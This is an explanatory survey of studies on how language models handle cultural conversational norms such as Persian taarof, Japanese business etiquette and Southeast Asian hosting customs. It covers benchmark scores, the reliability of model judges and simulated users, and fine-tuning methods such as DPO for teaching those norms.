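The learner speaks first. Its prompt has no separate line for the country, so it has to infer the country from details such as the place name. For example, it might admire the view of the terrace and say it would love to work together. Stacey might then joke about the weather and make no commitment. If the learner wrongly takes her manner to mean that she isn't interested in detail, it might stay vague, and she would have to turn the learner down.

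In its second turn, the learner gives the number of pallets, the dates and a price. Stacey says the price sounds fair and asks how long a contract it wants. The learner proposes three years and explains why that suits them both. In its fourth and last turn, the learner can confirm these terms or ask for a small discount. Asking for the discount would break the third norm and lose the contract. A test of a single reply could not include this norm, because the two sides would not have agreed on anything yet.

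The third norm is also awkward to test. Stacey has to check that the learner has shown all three norms before she grants the contract, but it can only show the third after she has agreed to something. The scenario therefore works only if she agrees to a smaller point first, such as the price. She may not do so in a conversation of four turns, and it is unclear how to score a norm that the learner had no chance to show.

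### Scores by country

After each conversation, Gemma 4 31B also acts as the judge. It receives the transcript and a checklist of the norms, and gives 1 if the learner followed all of them, 0 if it missed some or followed them only partly, and −1 if it broke any. Winning the contract doesn't affect the score, because a persuasive learner might win it without following the norms.

A score of 1 is hard to get. Scenarios based on CultureForest have three norms, and those based on CultureBank have one. If a learner showed each norm 70% of the time, independently of the others, it would show all three in only 34% of conversations.

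The six learners were small models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, far below the leading models of December 2026. Liu and colleagues ran 50 scenarios per country, three times for each learner. The last column gives the average when the learner could keep notes between conversations:

| Learner | China | France | Japan | New Zealand | Saudi Arabia | Average | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
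| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −0.25 | 0.01 | −0.28 | 0.27 | −0.04 | −0.06 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.26 | −0.19 | −0.21 | 0.40 | −0.11 | −0.07 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.29 | −0.13 | −0.27 | 0.18 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.47 | −0.24 | −0.27 | 0.21 | −0.11 | −0.17 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.38 | 0.17 | −0.25 | −0.18 | −0.06 |

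Every learner scored highest on New Zealand's scenarios and lowest on either China's or Japan's. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models' training data may explain the pattern. Stacey's scenario supports this, since two of her three norms require the learner to be direct and clear, which models tend to be by default. But the countries may also differ in how many of their scenarios have three norms, which alone could change the averages.

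### Notes from earlier conversations

People learn many norms by getting them wrong and noticing how others react. To test whether models can learn in a similar way, Liu and colleagues ran the same scenarios in three rounds. After each conversation, the learner wrote a few general rules based on the transcript and the change in its score. Before the next conversation, it received the rules it had written for the two most similar scenarios.

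The notes raised the average score of each of the six learners by 0.10 to 0.22. Most of the improvement came in the second round, and the third often added nothing. When Gemma 4 E4B continued for five rounds, its score rose from 0.21 to 0.35.

A second kind of memory, in which the learner updated its notes on the other person's beliefs, wishes and intentions at every turn, worked less well. It helped the Gemma and Qwen models to varying degrees, but both Llama models did worse with it than with no memory. One cold reply may be weak evidence about a norm, so a learner that revises its notes after every reply could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

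Asking the learner to reason before each reply had little effect. Only Qwen3 8B improved significantly, from −0.17 to −0.04, and Gemma 4 E2B got slightly worse. But the prompt allowed only one sentence of reasoning, and longer reasoning was switched off in the models that offer it. Models might do better if allowed to reason at length.

The gain from notes overstates how much the learners found out about each culture. In later rounds they met the same characters again, and the first set of notes they received always came from the same scenario. They also saw a score, which is clearer feedback than the subtle cues a real host might give.

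The results on new scenarios are therefore more informative. Gemma 4 E4B scored 0.12 higher with the notes it had already written than without them, and Qwen3 8B scored 0.06 higher. These gains are a little over half of Gemma's original gain and a third of Qwen's. Qwen's notes on Saudi Arabia didn't help it with new Saudi scenarios.

The notes were often on the right topic but missed the specific norm. For business meetings in Japan, for example, the documented norm is for the host to give a short greeting speech before the discussion starts. Gemma 4 E4B wrote that a visitor should respect the host's pace and not rush to begin. This advice is sensible and would probably prevent a mistake, but it doesn't mention the speech.

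Liu and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the notes were to the documented norms. For most learners, the notes on China and France were closest to the norms, and those on Japan and New Zealand were furthest. Yet the learners scored highest on New Zealand and poorly on China. The researchers see this as a gap between inferring a norm and following it. Alternatively, the learners may not have needed accurate notes for New Zealand, because their usual manner already suited it.

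### Norms that exist nowhere

A model could also improve because a bad score prompts it to draw on its training data. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues rewrote 15 norms so that they no longer matched any real culture. For example, "pay respect to seniors in all situations" became "pay respect to children in all situations". They named the character Agent 12345 and gave its culture as "unknown".

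Gemma 4 E4B averaged −0.42 without notes and −0.03 with them. Because the norms were invented, it must have learned something from the conversations or the scores. With only 15 scenarios, the size of the gain is uncertain, and the improvement from round to round was not statistically significant. Many of the norms simply reverse a real one, so a model that scored −1 for being polite might just switch to being rude, without having understood much about the other person.

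### Larger models and other languages

Qwen3 32B, a larger learner, scored 0.18 without notes and 0.31 with notes. Its score without notes was higher than that of any of the six small learners. Notes therefore still help at that size, but no results exist for the strongest current models, which may need them less.

Liu and colleagues also had Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3 8B talk in Chinese, French, Japanese and Arabic, while keeping the instructions in English. Without notes, Gemma's average for the four countries rose from 0.08 in English to 0.12 in those languages, and Qwen's rose from −0.27 to −0.15. Both changes are in the same direction as the Persian results from TaarofBench, but the scores are on different scales, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable.

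### A user who doesn't mention the norm

In Liu and colleagues' scenarios, the model takes part in the negotiation. *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes it an adviser instead. A simulated user asks for practical help with something like a dinner or a wedding, and never mentions the norm that the answer should respect.

In one conversation, the user is a young Chinese Christian woman in Singapore. A client from Kelantan, who calls himself "Encik", is coming to dinner at her small flat. She has only a wok and a rice cooker, and she asks what to cook and whether to wait for him before eating. The assistant receives only her messages. It should infer from the place and the title that the guest is probably a Malay Muslim, and so avoid pork and alcohol. In its first reply, it recommends halal ingredients, suggests asking about his diet and tells her to wait until he is seated.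 Over the following turns, she asks for a single menu, substitutes and a polite way to invite him to start. Finally, she asks how to serve the drinks and plates politely with only a small coffee table and two stools.

The test covers ten countries: Brunei, China, Indonesia, Japan, Korea, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. Tan and colleagues distinguish 58 groups within these countries, such as Tamil Hindus in Malaysia and Catholics in Vietnam, so they don't treat each country as a single culture. The topics range from food and gifts to funerals and medical care. Each assistant had 14,610 conversations, half in English and half in a language of the user's country.

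CultureConverse doesn't test ritual refusals. Its instructions for writing scenarios exclude any that are only about how to talk to somebody, and bar the simulated user from asking for drafts of messages. A model could do well by recommending a suitable gift, even if it couldn't explain how to offer it.

### What the 18 assistants scored

GPT-5 mini judged every conversation from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, with harmlessness including respect for taboos. It also recorded whether the assistant had avoided every hidden taboo and safety problem. The table shows the best model from each developer, plus GPT-5.4, which avoided the most problems:

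| Assistant | Helpful | Honest | Harmless | Average | No problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.80 | 4.60 | 4.45 | 4.28 | 87.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.58 | 4.28 | 4.47 | 4.11 | 91.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 3.69 | 3.54 | 4.24 | 3.82 | 85.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.38 | 3.94 | 4.08 | 3.80 | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.45 | 3.72 | 4.05 | 3.74 | 81.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.47 | 3.56 | 3.97 | 3.67 | 79.1% |
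| Nemotron 3 Super | 3.68 | 3.23 | 3.99 | 3.63 | 80.9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3.49 | 3.53 | 3.81 | 3.61 | 74.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.21 | 3.50 | 3.83 | 3.51 | 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.77 | 3.75 | 3.66 | 3.40 | 80.1% |
| All 18 assistants | 3.44 | 3.73 | 4.02 | 3.73 | 81.2% |

These are mostly small, fast or older models, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of December 2026. Conversations with a deliberate trap, such as a taboo the user doesn't know about, lowered the average score by only 0.04 to 0.08 points. The Gemini models scored 0.10 to 0.25 points higher in the local language than in English, while DeepSeek V3.1 scored lower.

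GPT-5 mini came first in a test that it also judged. Its lead is small for helpfulness and large for honesty, where the judge's instructions contain no reference facts. The judge has to use its own knowledge to decide whether, for example, a claim about a wedding custom in Medan is true, and GPT-5 mini's knowledge naturally fits its own answers better than it fits Nemotron's. Its lead may still be real, but the honesty scores are the least reliable part of the ranking.

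Tan and colleagues also trained two models with 8 billion parameters on 27,860 conversations to which GPT-5 mini had given full marks for assistance. The averages rose by 0.03 to 0.09 points. The Llama model became more helpful in English (from 2.70 to 3.06) but slightly less honest. Both models also gained between half a point and 2.5 points on other tests of cultural knowledge and safety. Tan and colleagues describe the gains as modest. GPT-5 mini wrote the training conversations, selected them and scored the results, so the models may partly have learned to write in a way that it scores highly.

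### How far to trust a model judge

Before their main experiment, Liu and colleagues compared two models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 32B, for the dual role of playing the character and acting as judge. Two people checked 60 verdicts from each model and accepted a verdict only if they both agreed with it. They accepted 92% of Gemma's verdicts and 73% of Qwen's. With samples this small, the true rates could plausibly be 82% to 96% for Gemma and 61% to 83% for Qwen. The models also judged different conversations, so Qwen's may have been harder to judge, perhaps because it played its characters less clearly.

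Even an accurate judge can't correct a conversation that went wrong earlier. GPT-6 Luna searched 60 successful conversations for cases where the character had given the answer away, and found them in 8.3%. The character might state the rule outright, or describe the learner as bowing when the learner hadn't written that they bowed.

For CultureConverse, 42 people from the relevant regions rated 1,250 conversations, with three ratings for each. GPT-5 mini's score was within one point of their average 90.1% of the time, while two people were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. This comparison slightly favors GPT-5 mini, because an average of three ratings varies less than a single rating. Scores are also likely to fall within one point of each other when nearly all of them are alike. In the main test, GPT-5 mini gave 93% of conversations a 4 for naturalness, so a program that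 always answered 4 would probably also have passed this check.

Among the 11 models that Tan and colleagues tried as judges, though, agreement with people ranged widely, from 45.0% for Grok 4.20 to 90.1% for GPT-5 mini.

A larger problem is that GPT-5 mini wrote the assistant's side of all 1,250 conversations and could see the hidden notes as it did so, so the check can't show whether GPT-5 mini rates other assistants fairly. It rated its own helpfulness about a third of a point lower than people did, but its honesty and harmlessness slightly higher.

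One of the published low scores also looks doubtful. A user in Malaysia says a neighbour brought *tuak*, an alcoholic drink, to a dinner, and asks whether to give a jar of it in return. The assistant says yes, because this matches what the neighbour did. GPT-5 mini gave the advice 1 out of 5 for harmlessness because the hidden notes included a warning against offering alcohol to Muslim guests. A person reading the conversation would probably notice that this neighbour had brought the alcohol, though some caution was reasonable because the user later mentions "mixed neighbours".

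### When one model has several parts

In Liu and colleagues' study, Gemma 4 31B both plays the character and scores the conversation. In CultureConverse, GPT-5 mini writes the detailed scenarios, plays the user, judges the result and is also one of the assistants. Using one model for several roles creates two separate risks.

The first is favouritism towards related models. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), which simulates customer complaints, each of four judges gave its largest advantage to models from its own family, although the effect was much smaller for GPT-5 than for the others. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that most judges had a stronger preference for related models than people and unrelated judges did. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found the same preference in medical conversations of every length from two to eight turns, with no clear sign that it became stronger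 or weaker in longer conversations.

*M-GATE* (2026), which covers grammar and translation, is the main contrary evidence. After controlling for answer quality, it found only a small preference, mostly in the judge from Google. Judging translations may depend less on taste than judging advice about a funeral does.

This matters for Liu and colleagues' comparison of learners, because the highest-scoring one was a Gemma model with a Gemma judge. They acknowledge that the scenarios' style may also have helped Gemma learners, since Gemini, another Google model, wrote them. The gain from notes is more reliable, because it comes from comparing each learner with itself and appeared in all three model families.

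The second risk is that a model makes the same mistake when playing the character and when judging the learner. If it wrongly predicts that a Japanese client would want a quick answer, it may play an impatient client and then praise the learner for hurrying. Liu and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the character and the judge the same written norms, but how a displeased client sounds still depends on the model.

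Changing only the judge doesn't fully solve the problem, because the old character's behaviour remains in the transcript. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) did this when it rescored its conversations with a judge from another developer. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents, went further and replaced the simulated user and the judge together, then ran every conversation again. The figures are success rates in per cent:

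| Model playing user and judge | Claude Opus 4.6's score | Gemini 3.1 Pro's score | GPT-5.4's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4 | 65.8 | 60.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.2 | 57.9 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0 | 34.2 | 47.4 |

Claude came first each time, and its lead was no larger when Claude played both parts. But GPT-5.4 overtook Gemini when GPT-5.4 played both parts, and Gemini's score fell by almost half between the first row and the last. The percentages are consistent with a set of 38 tasks, so a lead of 2.6 points would be a single task. The test shows how much a score can depend on which model plays the other person, though it isn't about culture.

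### Simulated people are too easy to talk to

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative. They gave more information at the start, objected less when something went wrong and often rated the result more favourably. The tested models may also behave differently with simulated users. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that the same models were more flattering, specific and opinionated with them than with people.

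Some groups are also harder to simulate than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran customer-service tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users substituted least well for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Changing the model that played the user changed success rates by up to 9 percentage points.

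The usual checks on a simulated user may miss such problems. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) deliberately biased a simulated user towards a particular agent. The bias changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of three sets of checks detected it.

An overly cooperative partner is a particular problem for ritual refusals, because the ritual requires somebody to insist. A simulated Iranian boss who accepts "no, please don't trouble yourself" at face value would end the scene after one refusal, and a judge based on the same model might fail to flag the error. It would help to give the simulated boss written instructions to offer again, or to have Iranians read some of the conversations with each tested model or play the boss in a few of them.

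## Experiments in teaching models the norms

Gohari Sadr and colleagues also tried to teach taarof to one of the models they tested, Llama 3 8B. They put examples in the prompt and tried two kinds of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Other researchers have used similar methods on norms from many countries. Most of this work is on small models, because they are cheap to train and their developers have published the weights, the numbers inside a model that determine its output.

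### Three ways to teach one refusal

Suppose that researchers want a model to answer the Iranian boss's offer of coffee with "no, please don't trouble yourself" instead of "yes, thanks".

The simplest method is to put examples in the prompt. Before the coffee scene, the prompt includes a few other scenes set in Iran, each with a fitting reply. In one, for example, an employee at first declines a present. The model's weights don't change, so the examples affect its replies only while they are in the prompt.

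In supervised fine-tuning, the researchers give the model the scene and the fitting reply, and adjust the weights to make that reply more likely. Training reduces a number called the loss, which in this case is

loss = −log π(y⁺ | x)

Here x is the scene, y⁺ is the fitting reply, and π(y⁺ | x) is the probability that the model writes that reply to that scene. The loss is zero when this probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. No training example marks "yes, thanks" as a mistake.

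Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses both replies. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of fitting models to people's ratings. For one pair of replies, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

- y⁺ is the preferred reply ("no, please don't trouble yourself") and y⁻ is the rejected one ("yes, thanks").
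- π is the model in training, and π₀ is a copy of the original model that stays fixed. Each ratio measures how much more likely a reply has become since training began.
- β is a positive number that controls how far the model moves from the original. With a larger β, a smaller change is enough to bring the loss down.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training makes the refusal ten times as likely as before and the acceptance a tenth as likely, the loss falls to about 0.49 with β at 0.1, a common setting. If these two changes were reversed, the loss would be about 0.95.

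Each training step pushes the probability of the refusal up and that of the acceptance down. The push is stronger when the model has moved in the wrong direction than when it has moved in the right one. But the loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it can also fall when both replies become less likely, as long as the probability of the acceptance falls faster. DPO may therefore do more to stop a model from saying "yes, thanks" than to teach it a particular refusal. That could be useful for taarof, where the model accepts by default and many different refusals would be appropriate.

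### What Llama 3 learned about taarof

Gohari Sadr and colleagues divided their 450 scenes into 345 for training and 105 for testing. For training they collected 532 labelled replies, some from the five models they had tested and some that GPT-4 wrote to be fitting or unfitting. The prompt method used twelve examples, one for each topic. The table gives the share of test scenes in which Llama 3 8B behaved as the answer key expects:

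| | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | 63.0% |
| Twelve examples in the prompt | 57.6% | Not reported |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 77.8% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 79.5% | 70.4% |
| Native speakers, on a different selection of scenes | 81.8% | 90.9% |

The right-hand column shows whether a model overuses taarof. A model that had learned to refuse everything would do badly there, and neither kind of fine-tuning had this effect. If we again treat every failure on the right as a misplaced use of taarof, Llama 3 initially used it 37% of the time, whether or not the scene called for it. After supervised fine-tuning, it used taarof 37 points more often when the scene called for it than when it didn't. The difference was 50 points after preference training and 73 points for native speakers.

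These numbers come from very few scenes. The percentages imply that 78 test scenes called for taarof and 27 did not, so twelve examples and supervised fine-tuning differ by one scene (45 against 46). The improvements in the right-hand column are two scenes for preference training and four for supervised fine-tuning. The scenes also come in groups of three versions. If a model mostly gets all three right or all three wrong, the 78 scenes are closer to 26 separate tests. In that case, preference training's lead over supervised fine-tuning could be chance, though its 42-point gain over the untrained model could not.

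Another weakness of the comparison is that supervised fine-tuning went through its data ten times and preference training only three. The supervised model gave the expected kind of reply in 93.5% of the training scenes that called for taarof, but in only 59.0% of the test scenes, so it had probably memorised a good deal of its training data. Fewer passes might have improved its test result. The preference-trained model did worse on its training scenes (68.4%) than on the test scenes (79.5%). Models seldom do better on new material, so the test scenes were probably easier for it, and 79.5% may slightly overstate its ability.

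The test scenes also resemble the training scenes. The researchers kept all three versions of a scene in the same set, which prevents near-copies between training and test. But both sets draw on the same 12 topics and 30 types of taarof, and many scenes share an expected behaviour word for word. A model that learned to decline a glass of water in training can use the same rule to decline coffee in the test.

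Some of Llama 3's replies suggest that it learned phrases more than the situations they fit. In one scene, two friends are at a cinema and the user offers to pay for the popcorn. After preference training, Llama 3 insisted on paying, as it should, but explained, "You're a guest in our home." GPT-4 marked the reply correct because the answer key only requires the speaker to insist. The supervised model failed a simple case in which an elderly neighbour offers a child some strawberries, because it accepted at once and asked for one.

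GPT-4 wrote two-thirds of the scenes and some of the training replies, and also judged the results. Llama 3 may therefore have learned in part to write refusals that GPT-4 recognises. A check by Iranian readers would settle this with fairly little effort. *CRISP* (2026) takes automatic judging further by training a model to score how well a reply suits an unstated norm. Training with these scores improved the behaviour of several other models, but it can also pass the scorer's mistakes on to every model trained this way.

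### Teaching more norms made models easier to mislead

Arif and colleagues took the three models from their CultureLens experiments and fine-tuned them on 5,984 CultureLens scenarios from 67 countries. They held out the other eight countries (Argentina, Egypt, Ethiopia, Germany, India, Indonesia, Japan and Russia). DeepSeek V4 Pro was given the Atlas's norm for each scenario and wrote the answers for the models to imitate.

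The plain version of the training used prompts that gave only the scene and the country. A second version added prompts that also stated a value, the true norm or a false norm. When the norm was false, the target answer began by correcting it. For instance, if a user wrote that Indonesians open presents immediately, the model should say that they usually don't, and then advise putting the present aside.

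The figures below are percentages of written answers that fitted the true norm, for the eight countries that the models had not trained on:

| Model and training | Country only | Country and true norm | Country and false norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 60.2 | 91.5 | 17.1 |
| Llama, plain | 67.0 | 99.5 | 6.3 |
| Llama, with false norms | 68.2 | 85.5 | 85.9 |
| Gemma, none | 62.5 | 93.8 | 15.7 |
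| Gemma, plain | 70.5 | 99.8 | 4.1 |
| Gemma, with false norms | 70.4 | 86.9 | 87.8 |
| Qwen, none | 73.7 | 95.3 | 47.3 |
| Qwen, plain | 77.3 | 100.0 | 18.3 |
| Qwen, with false norms | 74.4 | 88.8 | 93.4 |

Plain training improved ordinary advice but made all three models more likely to follow false norms stated in a prompt, even though none of the plain training prompts stated a norm. A likely explanation is that every training answer confidently states one local expectation and bases its advice on it, so the models do the same with any expectation a prompt supplies, true or false. The near-perfect scores with true norms fit this explanation.

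Adding false norms to the training largely fixed the problem. Arif and colleagues also measured the conflict inside the models between the stated norm and the country. This measure separated false norms from true ones with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.85 before training and 0.94 to 0.98 afterwards, where 0.5 is chance. After training, the models also gave less weight to whatever the prompt stated.

Models trained with false norms also became less likely to accept true ones. For the eight new countries, when the prompt stated the true norm, their share of fitting answers fell 6 to 7 points below that of the untrained models. Based on the figures in the table, training Llama and Gemma with false norms gives more fitting answers overall only if more than about one stated norm in twelve is false. For Qwen, the threshold is about one in eight. A system that retrieves text from unreliable websites might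 encounter that many false norms, but people describing the manners of their own family or town are probably wrong less often.

Some mistakes may also do more harm than others. A model that repeats a false norm misinforms the user, but one that wrongly corrects an Indonesian user about Indonesia also insults her. Arif and colleagues warn about this risk. They also found that the training made models less willing to go along with a genuine personal request. For example, if a Japanese host asks a guest to keep their shoes on this evening, the guest should do so, whatever the usual custom.

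It is also unclear how the trained models recognise a false norm. When given only the country, Llama gave fitting advice in 68% of cases for the new countries, but it resisted 86% of false norms about them. The false norm is itself a hint, since it is always the opposite of the right answer. Many of the false norms also describe ordinary British or American manners, such as opening a present at once, so the models may have learned to reject any statement that sounds Western. False norms from real users or outdated guidebooks would be a harder test.

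### Writing down the norm before answering

*NORMCRAFT*, from November 2026, uses two models. A "norm generator" reads the user's question and writes the norms that apply. A "responder" then reads the question and the norms, and writes the answer. Only the generator needs training, so the same generator can work with many responders.

The generator is a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 1,290 examples based on 610 norms from 124 countries and regions. The norms come from the *Whose Norms?* data, which draws partly on the Cultural Atlas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned them into three kinds of scenes, in which nobody has acted yet, somebody follows the norm, or somebody breaks it. For a norm about presents, a guest might be about to hand one over, or the host might already have put it aside or torn off the wrapping. The generator has to name the same norm each time, which should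 teach it to distinguish what people do from what they ought to do.

The main test used 483 questions from SafeWorld, an existing set of cultural queries, with a smaller Qwen3.5 model (4 billion parameters) as the responder. Coverage is the percentage of answers that mention at least one of the expected norms. Faithfulness is the average percentage of an answer's claims about norms that match the expected ones. GPT-5.6 Luna judged all the answers, and two people scored a sample of 50 questions:

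| How the responder answered | Coverage (judge) | Faithfulness (judge) | Coverage (people) | Faithfulness (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 52.4 | 31.7 | 51.0 | 27.5 |
| After its own fine-tuning | 58.8 | 39.1 | 55.0 | 36.5 |
| With norms from an untrained generator | 72.7 | 43.4 | Not scored | Not scored |
| The same, with three examples in the generator's prompt | 74.1 | 49.3 | 75.0 | 47.6 |
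| With norms from the trained generator | 76.8 | 53.2 | 73.0 | 45.8 |

Of the 24-point improvement in coverage, 20 points came from having a larger model, the generator, write down the norms before any training. When people did the scoring, putting three examples in the prompt worked slightly better than training, but with 50 questions the difference could easily be due to chance. Using an untrained Claude Opus 5.5 as the generator raised coverage to 84.3%, more than the trained 9-billion-parameter model did. Training a small generator may mainly be a cheap substitute for using a stronger model.

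The results on CultureBank, the collection of customs from social media, were more mixed. Coverage hardly changed (81.3% without the generator, 81.6% with it), while faithfulness rose from 17.2% to 28.1%. Fine-tuning the responder itself raised faithfulness more, to 34.9%, but lowered the responder's score on a multiple-choice test of social studies from 94.0% to 83.5%. Adding the generator instead, which leaves the responder unchanged, raised that score from 94.0% to 97.7%.

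The same generator improved SafeWorld answers for all fourteen responders the researchers tried, raising coverage by 14 to 36 points. The smallest models gained the most, and the largest model they tried had only 27 billion parameters, so the benefit for a leading model of December 2026 could be small.

The CultureLens experiments showed that the responder may not reject an inaccurate norm, and the generator gives no confidence estimate. However, the norm is written out, so a developer or user can inspect and correct it, which they can't do when a fine-tuned model just refuses the coffee. These tests also measure advice. Given the norm "decline a first offer", a responder would probably refuse the boss's coffee, but nobody has tried this on TaarofBench, where the harder scenes depend on recognizing when the norm doesn't apply.

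### Dialogues that include a mistake and its repair

No amount of training will cover every custom, so a model also needs to recover when it gets one wrong. For example, an employee who has accepted the boss's coffee too quickly might notice a pause and add, "But please, let me get it." To supply such examples, Hong, Choi and Kim (2025) built 10,800 conversations in American English, Chinese and Korean for *NormGenesis*. A speaker follows a norm in a third of them, breaks one in another third, and breaks one and then repairs the damage in the rest.

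The conversations cover 12 kinds of exchange, including compliments, replies to compliments, requests and apologies. GPT-4.1 wrote a short description of each situation and revised it using a few hand-corrected examples before writing the conversation. The revision mattered most for Korean, where unrevised text often had the wrong level of formality or showed friends moralising to each other. In one of the better conversations, Jihoon smiles awkwardly and says he was worried he had spoiled the mood. Seoyeon taps him on the shoulder and tells him it happens to her too.

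Hong and colleagues then fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o mini on a sample of these conversations and another on NormDial, an earlier set in English and Chinese that has no repairs. Each copy continued 100 conversations in which somebody had broken a norm. Human raters, who didn't know which model had written which continuation, preferred those from the model trained on the new data 82% of the time.

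Hong and colleagues credit the repairs, but the two training sets also differ in other ways, including the model that wrote them and the revision step. In a separate experiment that used only conversations without mistakes, Chinese raters chose the model trained on the new data 77% of the time, against 18% for the one trained on NormDial and 5% for the untrained model. Better writing may therefore explain much of the 82%. Training one model on the new conversations with the repairs and another without them would isolate the effect of the repairs.

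The most common sequence of steps in a repair differs by language. In English it is an explanation, an apology and then an offer to make up for the mistake. In Chinese the apology comes first, and in Korean the speaker begins with empathy. Each sequence accounts for only about a third of the repairs in its language. Hong and colleagues see the variation between languages as evidence that their method captures cultural differences. But GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations, so the pattern mostly reflects what that model has learned about how Koreans or Americans apologise. If GPT-4.1 exaggerates the differences, a model trained on these conversations will learn to exaggerate them too.

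### A general skill or one culture's rules?

A model can improve on a test without learning anything about the culture in question. Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs*, gave small models twelve examples from one Arab country and tested them on 13. The examples went either into the prompt or into a training method related to DPO. As a comparison, the researchers also used examples from Indonesia and the United States. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B with examples in the prompt:

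| Source of the twelve examples | Multiple choice | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 32.9% |
| Arab countries (average) | 69.3% | 35.8% |
| Aceh, Indonesia | 69.1% | 34.2% |
| Papua, Indonesia | 71.1% | 34.5% |
| United States | 68.7% | 35.0% |

Almheiri and colleagues conclude that cultural common sense can transfer even from outside the Arab world. A simpler reading is that the examples taught the model how to answer this kind of question. A model can't learn much about weddings in Yemen from twelve facts about American life, yet those facts helped almost as much as Arab examples did. In the completion version, which measures how likely the model finds the right ending of a sentence, scores stayed close to the 33% expected from guessing among three endings. Arab examples in the prompt also lowered the multiple-choice score of ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, from 69.9% to an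 average of 55.0%.

The twelve taarof examples need the same comparison. The 20-point gain could come from knowledge of taarof that the examples brought out, or just from the model seeing several polite refusals in a row. Testing with twelve examples from another country would help distinguish between these explanations.

CultureLens gives better evidence that training can carry over to other countries. Plain training raised ordinary scores by 4 to 8 points for the eight countries that the models had not trained on, compared with 5 to 12 points for the others. Shared customs between neighbouring countries explain part of the gain on the eight. Before training, the models had also often given accurate but irrelevant advice, and practice on any country could teach them to address the behaviour in question. Neither shared customs nor more relevant advice would let a model work out an unfamiliar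 custom, and even after training, no model reached 79% when given only the country. Resistance to false norms carried over completely, so it looks like a habit of checking, or perhaps of distrust.

Other attempts to teach broader lessons had modest results. Training made *NORMCRAFT*'s generator better at stating the norms in stories about everyday morality that involved no particular country, but putting three examples in the untrained version's prompt helped more. Liu and colleagues' learners kept notes between conversations, which helped less in new scenarios than in familiar ones. Tan and colleagues' fine-tuning for CultureConverse produced only small gains. It seems much easier to teach a model a single custom with a definite answer key than good manners in general.

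For taarof, Gohari Sadr and colleagues leave the question of transfer to future work. All their scenes are set in Iran, including those where taarof is out of place, so the check for overuse can't show whether the trained Llama 3 would also refuse coffee in London. Before training, Llama 3 depended on the words "in Iran" for part of its score, but training only on scenes set there could have made it rely less on those words. Researchers could test this by setting the same offers in other countries. A model that had learned a general skill would refuse more often in Tehran, accept as readily as before in London, and perhaps do better on scenes of Chinese gift-giving, where a first refusal is also common. If it began to refuse everywhere, the training would only have changed its default from accepting to refusing.

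## Evidence from users, and whether a model should adapt to their culture

A few experiments with real users examine whether a model's habits change how people write and whether people mind the way it talks, which tests with answer keys can't measure. These experiments are also relevant to a dispute about what a model should do when a user may come from a culture with different norms.

### American suggestions for Indian writers

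In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English: one about a favourite food, one about a favourite public figure, one about a favourite festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. They randomly chose 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive suggestions from GPT-4o. These were up to ten words long and appeared in grey as the person typed, like the autocomplete in Gmail. The researchers gave GPT-4o the topic but not the writer's country.

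GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a food and Christmas for a festival. The Indian writers' final choice of celebrity was never its first suggestion. They still relied on the suggestions more than the Americans did, with 53% of their finished text coming from GPT-4o, compared with 42% for the Americans.

To see whether the two groups wrote more alike, the researchers measured how similar the texts were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. They also trained a simple program to tell which country a writer came from:

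| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Program's accuracy, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Program's accuracy, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |

The emails are the most relevant to conversational norms, because they don't mention a favourite dish or festival that would reveal the writer's nationality. Indians wrote 55% of the emails in the group with suggestions, so always answering "Indian" would score 55%. The suggestions removed most of the differences that the program had used to tell the writers apart.

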